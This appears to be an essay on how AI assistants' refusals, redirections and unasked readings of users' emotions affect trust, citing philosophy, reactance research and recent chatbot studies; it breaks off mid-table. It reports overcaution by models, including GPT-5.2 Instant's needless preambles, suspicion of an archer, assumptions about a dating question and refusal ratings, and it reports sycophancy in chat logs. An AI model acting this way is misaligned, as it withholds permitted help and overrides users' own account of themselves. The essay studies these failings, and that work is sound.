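# How paternalism, redirection and misreading by conversational AI affect user trust

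## Trust, paternalism and resistance to being steered

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests made in ordinary language. They often do what the user asks, but sometimes they decline, send the user elsewhere, correct something the user believes, interject unprompted, or act on their own reading of what the user means or feels. Companies may want this behaviour to prevent harm to the user or others, to limit their own legal exposure, or because the assistant is bad at the task. The user usually sees only the reply, not the reason for it. Human-computer interaction researchers study how people react to such replies and whether they go on trusting and using the assistant, but most of the ideas they apply come from older work in psychology, linguistics and philosophy.

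Suppose a woman writes that she plans a three-day water fast next week and asks what to eat the day before and the day after. One assistant gives her a menu for both days, with a line about who should not fast. A second says it cannot help with fasting. This is a refusal, a reply that declines all or part of a request, openly or not. A third tells her to ask a dietitian. This is redirection, a reply that moves the user to a different topic, source of help or model than the one they chose. A fourth says she sounds unhappy with her body and asks how long she has felt this way, though she wrote nothing about her body. This is an interpretive override, a reply that puts the assistant's reading of what the user means or feels in place of the user's own. The last three replies fail her in different ways, and she may draw different conclusions from each.

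### What trust rests on

The standard account of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust is needed only when someone has something to lose. The woman may become ill if the menu is wrong, and she cannot easily check it.

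This willingness rests on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so someone may trust a colleague with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency helps but is not enough, since someone can be consistently selfish. Mayer and colleagues hold that the three can vary independently and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. They give the example of a possible mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to the junior employee. The junior employee may well keep quiet about mistakes around such a mentor.

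Under the model, different replies to the fasting request should damage different beliefs about the assistant. A flat refusal may suggest low ability, perhaps that the assistant knows nothing about fasting. If it answered a similar question last week, the inconsistency also counts against its integrity. A lecture on the dangers of dieting is more likely to suggest ill will, or at least contempt. The woman can read the referral to a dietitian as care or as a company protecting itself, which is the self-interest that the definition of benevolence excludes. The override probably does the widest damage, since it looks both inaccurate and presumptuous. A designer who wants to repair trust has to know which belief was damaged. In *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) similarly distinguish users who distrust a machine as faulty from users who distrust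 it as malicious. Better answers will help with the first kind of distrust but may not reduce the second.

It is disputed whether people can trust software. Some philosophers call the idea a category error: trust involves beliefs about motives and commitments, and a program has none, so people can only depend on it as they depend on a bridge. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) collects three replies. One is that AI systems lack the law-like regularity that mere dependence on a tool presupposes. This reply seems the weakest, because some tools are also unpredictable, and people don't feel betrayed by them. Another is that many users experience the relation as trust even though they know no person is on the other side. That is enough for research on users' reactions, which concerns what people perceive. The third is that people can trust a machine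 indirectly, through those who built and tested it. Manzini and colleagues treat the assistant and its developer as separate targets of trust, so a refusal may leave a user's opinion of the model intact and lower her opinion of the company.

### Trust and use

People's use of a system does not always reflect their trust in it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because time is short or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives.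 An office worker whose employer pays for one assistant may return to it every day but believe little of what it writes. Reliance includes behaviours such as following advice or coming back, so visit logs measure reliance, and trust needs to be measured separately.

More trust is not always better. In one of Lee and See's cases, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first failure misuse, which may result from trusting a system beyond its capabilities, and the second disuse, which may result from trusting it less than its capabilities warrant. The aim is for trust to match capability. By that standard, a refusal that makes the woman doubt the assistant's medical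 advice does no harm if that advice is poor, but it does harm if she also stops trusting the assistant with her spreadsheets, which it handles well.

Lee and See also adapt the three grounds of trust to machines: performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Users can observe performance but mostly have to infer process and purpose, and a refusal without an explanation gives them little to infer from. Much of the dispute over paternalism depends on what users infer, because whether an act is paternalistic depends on the reason for it.

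### Paternalism, actual and perceived

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, if:

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
- the first party does it only because of a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

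Dworkin calls the condition about liberty the hardest to specify. He imagines a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. An assistant that withholds a menu is much like the father. The woman can find a menu elsewhere, and it is not obvious that anyone owed her one. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a later philosophical paper, uses a wider definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. Under that definition, the reply about her body counts as paternalism more easily than the refusal does, even if the assistant then gives her a menu.

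The condition about reasons causes the most trouble in practice. An assistant that refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour is not being paternalistic, because it is protecting the neighbour. A company that blocks all talk of fasting to avoid lawsuits is protecting itself. It may also block the topic because some people who ask about it have eating disorders, which fits what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, where a rule restricts more people than it protects. The woman receives the same reply whatever the company's reason.

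Perceived paternalism is the user's impression that the assistant limits or steers her for her own good without her consent. This impression can be wrong, as when she feels patronised by a rule that lawyers wrote with no thought of her welfare. She may also never notice that an assistant is being paternalistic. Dworkin's second condition requires only the absence of consent, and someone who does not know what is happening has not consented to it. His examples include a physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he did not. An assistant does something similar when it drops the riskier options from a list for the user's good without telling her. She has no reason to resent the omission until she discovers it, and complaints and research questionnaires can only record what users perceive.

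Some people think paternalism can be justified, and the distinction they draw between soft and hard paternalism applies well to assistants. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can make him understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is permissible, at least sometimes, to stop him anyway. Dworkin describes the soft view as one about the state, but *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) states more generally that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. A soft paternalist assistant might ask the woman whether she has a medical condition that makes fasting dangerous and then give her the menu, while a hard paternalist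 one would withhold it whatever she answered.

Dworkin also distinguishes means from ends. A weak paternalist may interfere with people's mistakes about facts but not with their values. He will restrain a man who jumps from a window believing he will float, but not a man who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Correcting the woman's beliefs about what fasting does to the body is an argument about means, whereas telling her that she should not want to fast challenges her ends, and she may well react to it differently.

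### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm gave the best-known account of that reaction, called reactance, in 1966. Reactance is the anger and urge to resist that people feel when they think something threatens their freedom to choose. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as a causal chain.

*New Directions in Reactance Research* explains that Brehm's theory concerns specific freedoms that people believe they have, and that reactance is stronger when the freedom is more important or the threat to it more severe. Someone whose assistant planned a fast for her last month loses such a freedom if it now declines, whereas someone who never expected her bank's chatbot to plan meals loses nothing when it declines. The theory therefore implies that a new restriction will provoke more anger if people have got used to using the assistant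 without it.

The next element is the threat, which can be anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. Attempts at persuasion count, so advice can be a threat even when the user gets what she asked for. Reactance follows. Brehm considered it a hypothetical state that nobody could measure directly, but later researchers measured it as a combination of anger and counter-argument. Finally, the person tries to restore the freedom. She can do so directly by doing the forbidden thing, such as getting the menu from another assistant, or indirectly by rejecting the message, denying that there was a threat, or criticizing the source. If she decides that the assistant is stupid, a survey may record low perceived ability when the cause was a threat to her freedom.

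In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) told students at Duke University that they would write essays on five issues and that a partner in another room would choose which side they took. Each student then received a note, supposedly from her partner but actually from the experimenters, assigning her the side she already favoured on the first issue, federal aid to church-run schools. In the control group, the note expressed a preference and added "if it's all right with you". In the other groups, it began "I've decided". The researchers then measured each student's opinion on the issue again on a 31-point scale.

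| What the student received | Average movement towards her own original side |
|---|---|
| A polite request, more notes to come | +1.37 |
| An order, no more to come | −0.27 |
| An order, more to come | −4.17 |

Students who expected a series of orders moved away from their own opinion because someone had told them to defend it. A single order had no reliable effect compared with a request. The groups rated their partner's likability and competence almost equally, which suggests that people can resist a source without thinking less of it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* draws the same distinction in theory, listing threats to freedom, concern about deception and reluctance to change as separate motives.

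The experiment is a limited guide to assistants. The polite note was more courteous than the order, but it also gave the student a say, so either courtesy or choice could explain the result. The partner was also supposedly a fellow student, not a machine. Machines can provoke reactance too. In *Don’t touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, people reported more anger when a setting changed without a justification. Other researchers have since run experiments with chatbots.

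### Face

Linguists approach the same friction through politeness. Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, a person's public self-image. A teaching handout from HEC Paris (2023) summarises positive face as the desire to be liked and approved of, and negative face as the desire to act freely and without imposition. A face threat is anything said or done that offends either desire. Ordering the woman to see a doctor threatens her negative face, and calling her plan foolish threatens her positive face. Speakers soften such acts with hedges, apologies and reasons. Other scholars have questioned whether the theory holds across cultures, as Brown and Levinson proposed, but O'Driscoll (2007), in *Brown and Levinson's face*, argues that the two kinds of face are useful for studying interaction across cultures even outside the original model.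 An assistant can use softer wording to reduce a face threat while still withholding the menu.

### What the evidence has to settle

All of these theories imply that steering has a drawback, but they differ on where it arises. A designer has to use the evidence to answer three questions.

1. How do users react to being steered? If the account of trust is right, a refusal, a redirection and an override should damage different beliefs, and a single satisfaction score will blur them together.
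2. Does manner matter as much as content? Manner is how the assistant words and delivers a reply; content is what the reply gives, withholds or concludes. Politeness theory gives manner a large role. Dworkin's conditions give it almost none, since a courteous restriction is still a restriction.
3. Does repeated friction make people stop using the assistant? Friction is anything in an exchange that blocks, delays or diverts the user from what she asked for. The Duke students reacted to the prospect of a series of orders far more than to a single one, but they could not take their essays to a different partner. Most users of assistants can.

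## Reading what the user means without overriding it

An assistant must interpret a request before it can help, refuse or redirect, and most requests leave a lot out. The woman planning a three-day fast did not mention her age, her health or her reasons, yet the assistant cannot write a menu without assuming some of these. It has to guess to be useful, but it may guess wrong, or guess about something she considers her own business, and often she cannot see that it has guessed.

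### How an assistant comes to act on a guess

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other by asking, confirming and correcting, which psychologists call grounding. Earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that language models do this far less than people and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other.

The model has only the user's words, and sometimes details saved from earlier chats, to indicate her purpose or mood. It fills the gaps from its training. It learned which replies suit which kinds of message, first from a vast amount of text and then from examples and ratings that its developer supplied. If her message resembles those of people in trouble, she is likely to get the reply meant for them.

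Developers have good reason to make assistants alert to distress. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. These users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of those cases. In August 2025, after press coverage of teenage suicides, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathic and have it mention crisis lines.

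Watching for distress also produces false alarms, because most users are not in crisis. Suppose that 1 message in 100 comes from someone in distress, and that an assistant spots 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of the messages it flags come from people who are not in distress. These rates are invented, but real classifiers make the same kind of mistake. Moore and colleagues had a language model search their logs for users' violent thoughts, with a strict threshold and the three preceding messages for context. Two of the researchers read all 133 flagged messages and agreed with only 82 of the flags.

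It may still be right to accept many false alarms, since missing a suicidal user is far worse than irritating a calm one. How much a false alarm harms the calm user depends largely on how the assistant responds. A crisis line number at the end of a full answer takes her a few seconds to read, but comforting her instead of answering leaves her without the information she asked for.

### Bad intent, distress and rewriting

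An assistant can misread the fasting request in at least three ways. It can assume bad intent, for example that the woman wants to force the fast on someone else. It can assume distress, as in the reply about her unhappiness with her body. Or it can change "I plan a three-day water fast" to "you want to lose weight quickly" and answer that instead.

Different evidence would expose each mistake. The woman cannot easily show that she has no bad intent, because someone with bad intent would deny it too. She is the best judge of her own distress, though she can be wrong. Anyone can check whether the assistant changed her words by comparing its version with what she typed.

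The mistake most likely to lead to paternalism in Dworkin's sense is assuming distress, since an assistant that thinks she is fragile may withhold the menu for her own good. Rewriting may involve no concern for her welfare, only carelessness. She may resent all of the mistakes equally, and a designer won't be able to tell which one to fix from a complaint that the assistant was "condescending".

### GPT-5.2 Instant and its replacement

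In March 2026 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's most-used model, GPT-5.2 Instant, made two of these mistakes. The announcement of its update, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), shows the old and new models' answers to the same questions.

One user asked for help working out an arrow's path over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help with the physics but declined to give calculations for hitting a real target at long range, because it said they could make a weapon more effective. It then listed five kinds of help it considered safe, such as examples with fictional numbers or a game simulator, before it gave formulas for range, height and flight time and explained air drag. It ended by asking whether the question was for a game, a story, physics study or real archery, and said it could proceed with a safe version either way. The user had not mentioned a target, and archers shoot at distant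 targets for sport.

GPT-5.3 Instant simply agreed to help. Its reply requested the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and speed, the distance and the wind. It also gave a worked example in which an arrow leaving at 91 metres per second flies about 845 metres without air drag, compared with 200 to 350 metres for real arrows.

In comparing the two answers, OpenAI says the old model eventually answers but starts with a long preamble about what it cannot do. That comment describes a change in manner, but the content changed too. Both answers give the range formula R = v² sin(2θ)/g and ask whether the scenario is real or fictional. The new model asks this to help it choose a calculation, whereas the old one made the user account for their motives even though the reply was unlikely to change anything. The old model also withheld calculations for a real target, while the new one offered to find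 the launch angle for a given distance. The comparison therefore cannot show whether users disliked the preamble or the restriction.

The other telling question was "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's gender imbalance, long working hours and dating apps, assured the user that none of this made them unlovable, and offered to "diagnose this properly". The user had not suggested that they were broken. They may have been sad, but they may equally have been curious, bored or annoyed with the apps.

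OpenAI praised the new answer for leaving out the opening reassurance. But GPT-5.3 Instant still began by saying that people who struggle with dating there usually have nothing wrong with them, and near the end it called the problem "Not a personal failure". It also told the user that, judging by how they talked about relationships, they tended to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth, and it mentioned their coming move to New York. Nothing in the printed question supports any of this. The model may have drawn on earlier chats, so the remark about New York could be accurate, but the list of traits is still an interpretation that nobody asked for. OpenAI chose this answer to show the improvement, which suggests it was looking more for irritating phrases than for unsupported readings of the user.

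The company itself described the fault more broadly, writing that GPT-5.2 Instant could come across as overbearing or as making "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer needless refusals, less moralizing before an answer and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It published figures for factual accuracy, including a 26.8% drop in hallucination rates on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web, but none for refusals, assumptions or tone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much any of those improved.

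Reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions over the old model's tone rest on social media posts. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* draws on complaints from Reddit and gives no number of cancellations, and people who say they are leaving may stay or have other reasons for going. The posts are better evidence of how the replies felt. Users wrote that they felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and the model assumed they were panicking, which is a clear example of perceived paternalism.

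### Measuring override

OpenAI could have counted unwarranted assumptions if it had defined them. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) proposes a way to do this for emotions. Kim works on emotion AI, software that infers what people feel from their words, voices or faces. The paper begins with a job applicant whom such software rejected after scoring her enthusiasm in a video interview as low. She told Kim that she had been nervous and that in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score. She lacked what Kim calls affective sovereignty, the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions.

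To build this right into software, Kim changes what the software tries to minimise. An ordinary classifier minimises its prediction errors. Kim's risk function has three parts:

risk = prediction loss + override cost + manipulation penalty

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The override cost penalizes contradicting the user's own account, and the manipulation penalty applies to influencing someone's emotions by coercion or deceit.

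An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the override cost. A user writes "I'm fine", and the system estimates an 80% probability that he is upset. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.2 for calling him upset and 0.8 for calling him fine. Asking him carries a penalty of 0.3 for delay and annoyance. Without an override cost, the system should tell him that he is upset. Adding an override cost of 1 for contradicting him raises the penalty for calling him upset to 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged, so asking becomes the best choice. Kim's rule similarly has the system abstain and ask when it is uncertain or would go against the user's stated preferences. The formula does not determine the size of the override cost, so someone has to decide how bad it is to contradict a person about his own feelings, and the answer may differ between a crisis line and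 a recipe app.

Kim's *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (2026) also proposes a measure of the result, the Interpretive Override Score. It is the share of conversational turns in which the system supplies an emotional interpretation before the user has produced one. An assistant that does so in 13 of 40 turns would score 32.5%.

Elsewhere Kim defines the same score differently, as how often the system contradicts the user's self-report. Telling the fasting woman that she sounds unhappy with her body names an emotion before she does, but contradicts nothing she has reported. If a user writes that he is just tired and the assistant replies that he seems anxious, it contradicts him, although he described his state first. An evaluator needs to count these separately. Counting early labels also treats welcome and insulting guesses alike, and a single hurtful remark in a 40-turn chat yields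 a score of only 2.5%. Neither version would count the suspicion in the archery answer, because both cover only emotions.

So far Kim has tested the approach only in simulation. A procedure called DRIFT checks how certain the system is, whether its next step complies with policy and whether that step might be coercive. It passes doubtful cases to the user to confirm, correct or reject. Over ten runs, the average score fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, or from about 13 turns in 40 to about 6. The rate of repeated mistakes after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%.

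The system achieved this by deferring about 70% of its decisions to the user. Kim sees that as respect, but it makes the fall in the score less impressive. A system that held back at random 70% of the time would cut a score of 32.4% to about 10% without any skill in choosing when to speak. Kim's later essay also credits the fall to a notice and an opt-out and does not mention DRIFT. Kim had planned but not run a study with 48 people, so there is no evidence yet on whether real users would welcome so many questions about their feelings.

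Some people want an outside reading. A man who asks whether his email sounds angry is inviting the assistant to name an emotion first. *Delegated precision*, a theoretical paper on how outside labels affect people's understanding of their own feelings, makes the point that a person may rationally prefer a more reliable external signal while remaining free to question or reject it. By contrast, Keito Inoshita, whose work is treated as an extension of Kim's in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, argues from measurement that a system can be highly confident in an emotion label without having recovered what the person's feeling meant. The two positions are compatible if the user has the final say. On that view, whether the assistant drops its reading when the user rejects it matters more than who names the emotion first, and Kim's measure of repeated mistakes comes closer to capturing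 this than the override score does.

### When the assistant polishes the user's words

An assistant can also change what a user said, without contradicting her or naming any emotion, by restating her thought in smoother and more confident words. Kim worries about this because the override score does not detect it. Research on putting feelings into words suggests that searching for the right word helps people regulate the feeling, and Kim infers that a ready-made phrase, even an accurate one, might end that search early. Therapists also restate what clients say, but they then wait, whereas a chatbot goes straight on. Kim does not claim that such summaries are harmful in general and concedes that no current measure captures the effect.

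To show that the habit is common, Kim cites Moore and colleagues, who classed 36.3% of the chatbot messages in their logs as reflective summaries, meaning restatements that show the user the chatbot has understood. Kim calls this the most frequent chatbot behaviour in the study, and Moore and colleagues describe it as the most common form of sycophancy, but two other behaviours were more common by their own counts. Praise or encouragement appeared in 65% of chatbot messages, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

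The sample is very unusual. Moore and colleagues recruited people, many of them through a support group, who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and dropped logs that showed no signs of delusion. Some of the 19 participants believed they had supernatural powers or had discovered new physics. Nearly a third of the 391,562 messages came from one person. The 36.3% is an average of the participants' individual rates, so that person does not dominate it, but it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots summarize in ordinary use. The study had no comparison group of people whose chats went well.

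The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and the researchers checked 20 messages for this category. The model marked nine as reflective summaries, and most human raters agreed on only three of those. If that ratio held across all the messages, the true figure would be nearer 12%, though nine messages are far too few to estimate a rate. After reviewing one of the disagreements, Moore and colleagues suggest that the model may be better than people at spotting summaries.

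More importantly, Moore and colleagues' definition excludes most restatements that would override the user's meaning. Raters had to leave out any restatement that added new content or went well beyond what the user had said. Moore and colleagues give "It sounds like an incredibly painful and unfair experience" as an example of a message that does not qualify, because it extrapolates. So the 36.3% is meant to cover only faithful summaries.

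A neat summary can still be faithful to what the user means. "You're fasting for three days and want menus for the day before and the day after" preserves the woman's meaning and lets her catch a mistake. "You want to reset your relationship with food" replaces her meaning, however kindly, and any advice based on it answers a question she did not ask. Only she can judge whether a summary matches what she meant, so an evaluator would have to ask users and could not rely on a classifier alone. Kim's concern that even accurate summaries weaken people's own search for words is a separate hypothesis, and the chat logs provide no test of it.

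### Asking, stating the assumption or answering literally

An assistant that is unsure what the woman means has three honest options. It can ask whether she has a condition that makes fasting dangerous. It can state its assumption and proceed: "Assuming you are a healthy adult and not pregnant, here are two menus." Or it can take her request at face value and answer it.

Asking users about their preferences has the best evidence, but the results are mixed. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half received a recommendation immediately. For the other half, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored the recommendation to the answers. Each person saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, one brief called for a smart lock within a week, and the faulty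 recommendation was for a lock that the user could install alone, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply as it stood (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |

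People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. Their reliance on the assistant changed but their trust in it did not, the kind of divergence Lee and See describe. They were also more likely to accept a reply with a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it lay elsewhere (43%). For example, if the assistant asks the woman about her health, she may feel so well looked after that she overlooks the almonds in the menu, even though she mentioned her nut allergy.

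The replies that followed questions also matched people's preferences, so part of the rise in acceptance may come from better recommendations rather than the questions themselves. That explanation fits the sound replies better than the faulty ones, which broke requirements that participants could see on the screen. Participants may also have cared less than real buyers, because their purchases were imaginary and the researchers had written the request they sent.

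The experiment reveals little about when questions annoy people because the researchers had screened the questions for relevance and offered two ready-made answers to each. Other studies that Zheng and colleagues review are more useful. In web search, good clarifying questions led people to explore more and search better, while poor ones hindered them. Another study found that clarifying questions raised trust and confidence but demanded more mental effort. A sensible rule is to ask only when the answer would change the reply. The question about the woman's health meets that standard, unlike the one at the end of GPT-5.2 Instant's archery answer.

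Stating the assumption saves the user a turn and still lets her correct a mistake. Some research supports this indirectly, though none of it directly compared stating an assumption with the alternatives. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which conversational systems that explained what they had failed to understand, and offered options, reduced users' sense of effort and strengthened their trust. They also cite a finding that people rely less on answers in which a model expresses uncertainty in the first person, so a stated assumption might counteract the carelessness that questions seem to produce. The method suits facts much better than feelings. "Assuming you are not diabetic" is useful, but "assuming you are anxious about your weight" still overrides the user, though more politely.

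Answering literally avoids rewriting the user's request, and it would have served the archer and probably the person asking about San Francisco. It works badly when the request is too vague or when a plain answer would be dangerous for a substantial share of the people who send it. An assistant that answers literally can still respond to distress that a user has expressed. If the woman writes that she hopes the fast will kill her, that sentence is part of the message the assistant has to answer.

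None of these options helps much when the assistant suspects bad intent, because a user who is asked about their motives can give whatever answer is convenient. The assistant does better to judge how dangerous the information would be if given to everyone likely to ask for it, and to reply on that basis without accusing the user.

### What developers have written down

Two large developers publish rules on how their models should interpret requests. These rules are evidence of what the companies want, but not of how their models behave. For example, OpenAI had already published its Model Spec, which describes intended model behaviour, when GPT-5.2 Instant's responses included assurances that people were not broken.

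In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new arguments. Claude should not presume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic's examples of excessive caution include assuming bad intent on thin evidence, adding needless caveats and moralizing unasked. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This approach is close to soft paternalism, and a model following it would probably give the woman her menu.

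OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that it wants models to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This context gives a model more evidence of what a user wants, but also more opportunities to guess. The dating answer, which listed what the user wants from relationships, shows how a model can overreach by inferring a person's character from a short question.

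Two of the revised Spec's five values, human agency and care, bear on paternalism. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The two agree in easy cases but may conflict over the fasting request, where agency is a reason to give the menu and care may be a reason to ask about her health first, or to do more. OpenAI had already argued in March, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that if its models chose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reason for OpenAI to be modest about its own judgement, and it applies at least as strongly to the good of a single user, who usually knows more about her own life than OpenAI does.

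The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that in many of the added examples several considerations already favour the same answer, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. For reading intent, a hard case would be one in which the user's words are calm, the context hints at trouble, and both a plain answer and a worried one could do harm.

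## Declining a request

An assistant may understand a request and still decide not to fulfil all of it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of refusal with a full answer. One of the test questions was how to make fire without matches. The table shows all five types of response to that question, in wording invented for illustration.

| Reply | What the assistant does | Possible answer |
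|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and says why | "I can't help with that, because outdoor fires can spread and hurt people." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't give instructions, but I can suggest some resources on camping safety." |
| Partial compliance | Speaks in general terms, leaves out the usable part and does not say that it is declining | "Most methods rely on friction, sparks or sunlight, and success depends on dry materials and practice." |
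| Full compliance | Answers the question | "Use a magnifying glass to focus sunlight on dry grass. When it smokes, blow gently until it catches." |

A camper who gets the fourth answer learns something true but can't use it to light a fire. He also can't tell from the answer that the assistant could have given him more.

### How people rated the five replies

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, they picked two topics from a list of five. The researchers supplied a question on each topic and a motive for asking it, which was benign for one question and malicious for the other. For a question about fire, for example, the benign motive was to prepare for a camping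 trip, and the malicious one was to burn evidence of a crime. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

Every participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind. The chatbots refused only malicious requests for some participants and only benign ones for the others. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 rated replies. The averages below follow from the effects Zheng and colleagues report.

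| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Seemed transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 | 2.72 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. They base this on how much worse each reply did than a full answer. Flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance by 1.11, about 60% less. The frustration score itself was only a third lower with partial compliance, at 3.41 compared with 5.15 for flat refusal.

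The researchers also asked participants how well each reply matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. This rating explained 73% of the variance in satisfaction (the differences between scores) and 61% of the variance in willingness to use the chatbot again. The assigned motive explained almost none of either. The link between fit and satisfaction is weaker than it looks, because participants rated both in the same questionnaire, moments apart, and someone who likes a reply will tend to say that they expected it. The differences in the table are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which kind of reply each person saw.

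Users' motives probably had more than a negligible effect on their reactions to refusals. In a further analysis, Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones. Their statistical model has separate terms for the motive and for whether the reply suited it, but these terms can't be interpreted separately because every refusal of a benign request is unsuitable by definition. Adding them together gives the opposite result for flat refusals, with satisfaction about 0.7 points lower when the motive was benign. People seem to have disliked a flat refusal more when they had done nothing to deserve it. For partial compliance, the motive made almost no difference.

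All of these participants judged scripted requests rather than their own. The researchers could not check whether people stayed in role, and someone only imagining a crime loses nothing when a chatbot declines to help. Reactance theory predicts more anger when the freedom at stake is important, so real users may react more strongly than these participants did. The scripts may also have made partial compliance seem more acceptable than it would be in real use, because participants who didn't have to light a fire had little reason to notice that the reply never explained how.

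### Giving a reason or an alternative

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal: a brief denial without a reason, and factual, diverting and opinionated denials. They ran two studies, one on requests that a model was technically unable to fulfil and the other on requests that its policies restricted. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

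Both teams found that people dislike an unexplained refusal most, but their findings on redirection differ. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked redirection no better than an explained refusal and found it less transparent. The wording may explain this, since the sample redirection in their study offers to suggest "some general resources" without naming any.

Compared with a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation scored 1.5 points higher for transparency but reduced frustration by only about half a point. A user who understands why the assistant declined still doesn't have what he asked for. The way an assistant declines matters, but in this experiment the biggest improvement over a flat refusal came from the reply that also gave people some information.

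### Refusals of users' own requests

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied requests that people had written themselves on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, sees replies from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier, which labelled 88% of a test set correctly. Pasch then used the classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons.

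| Reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
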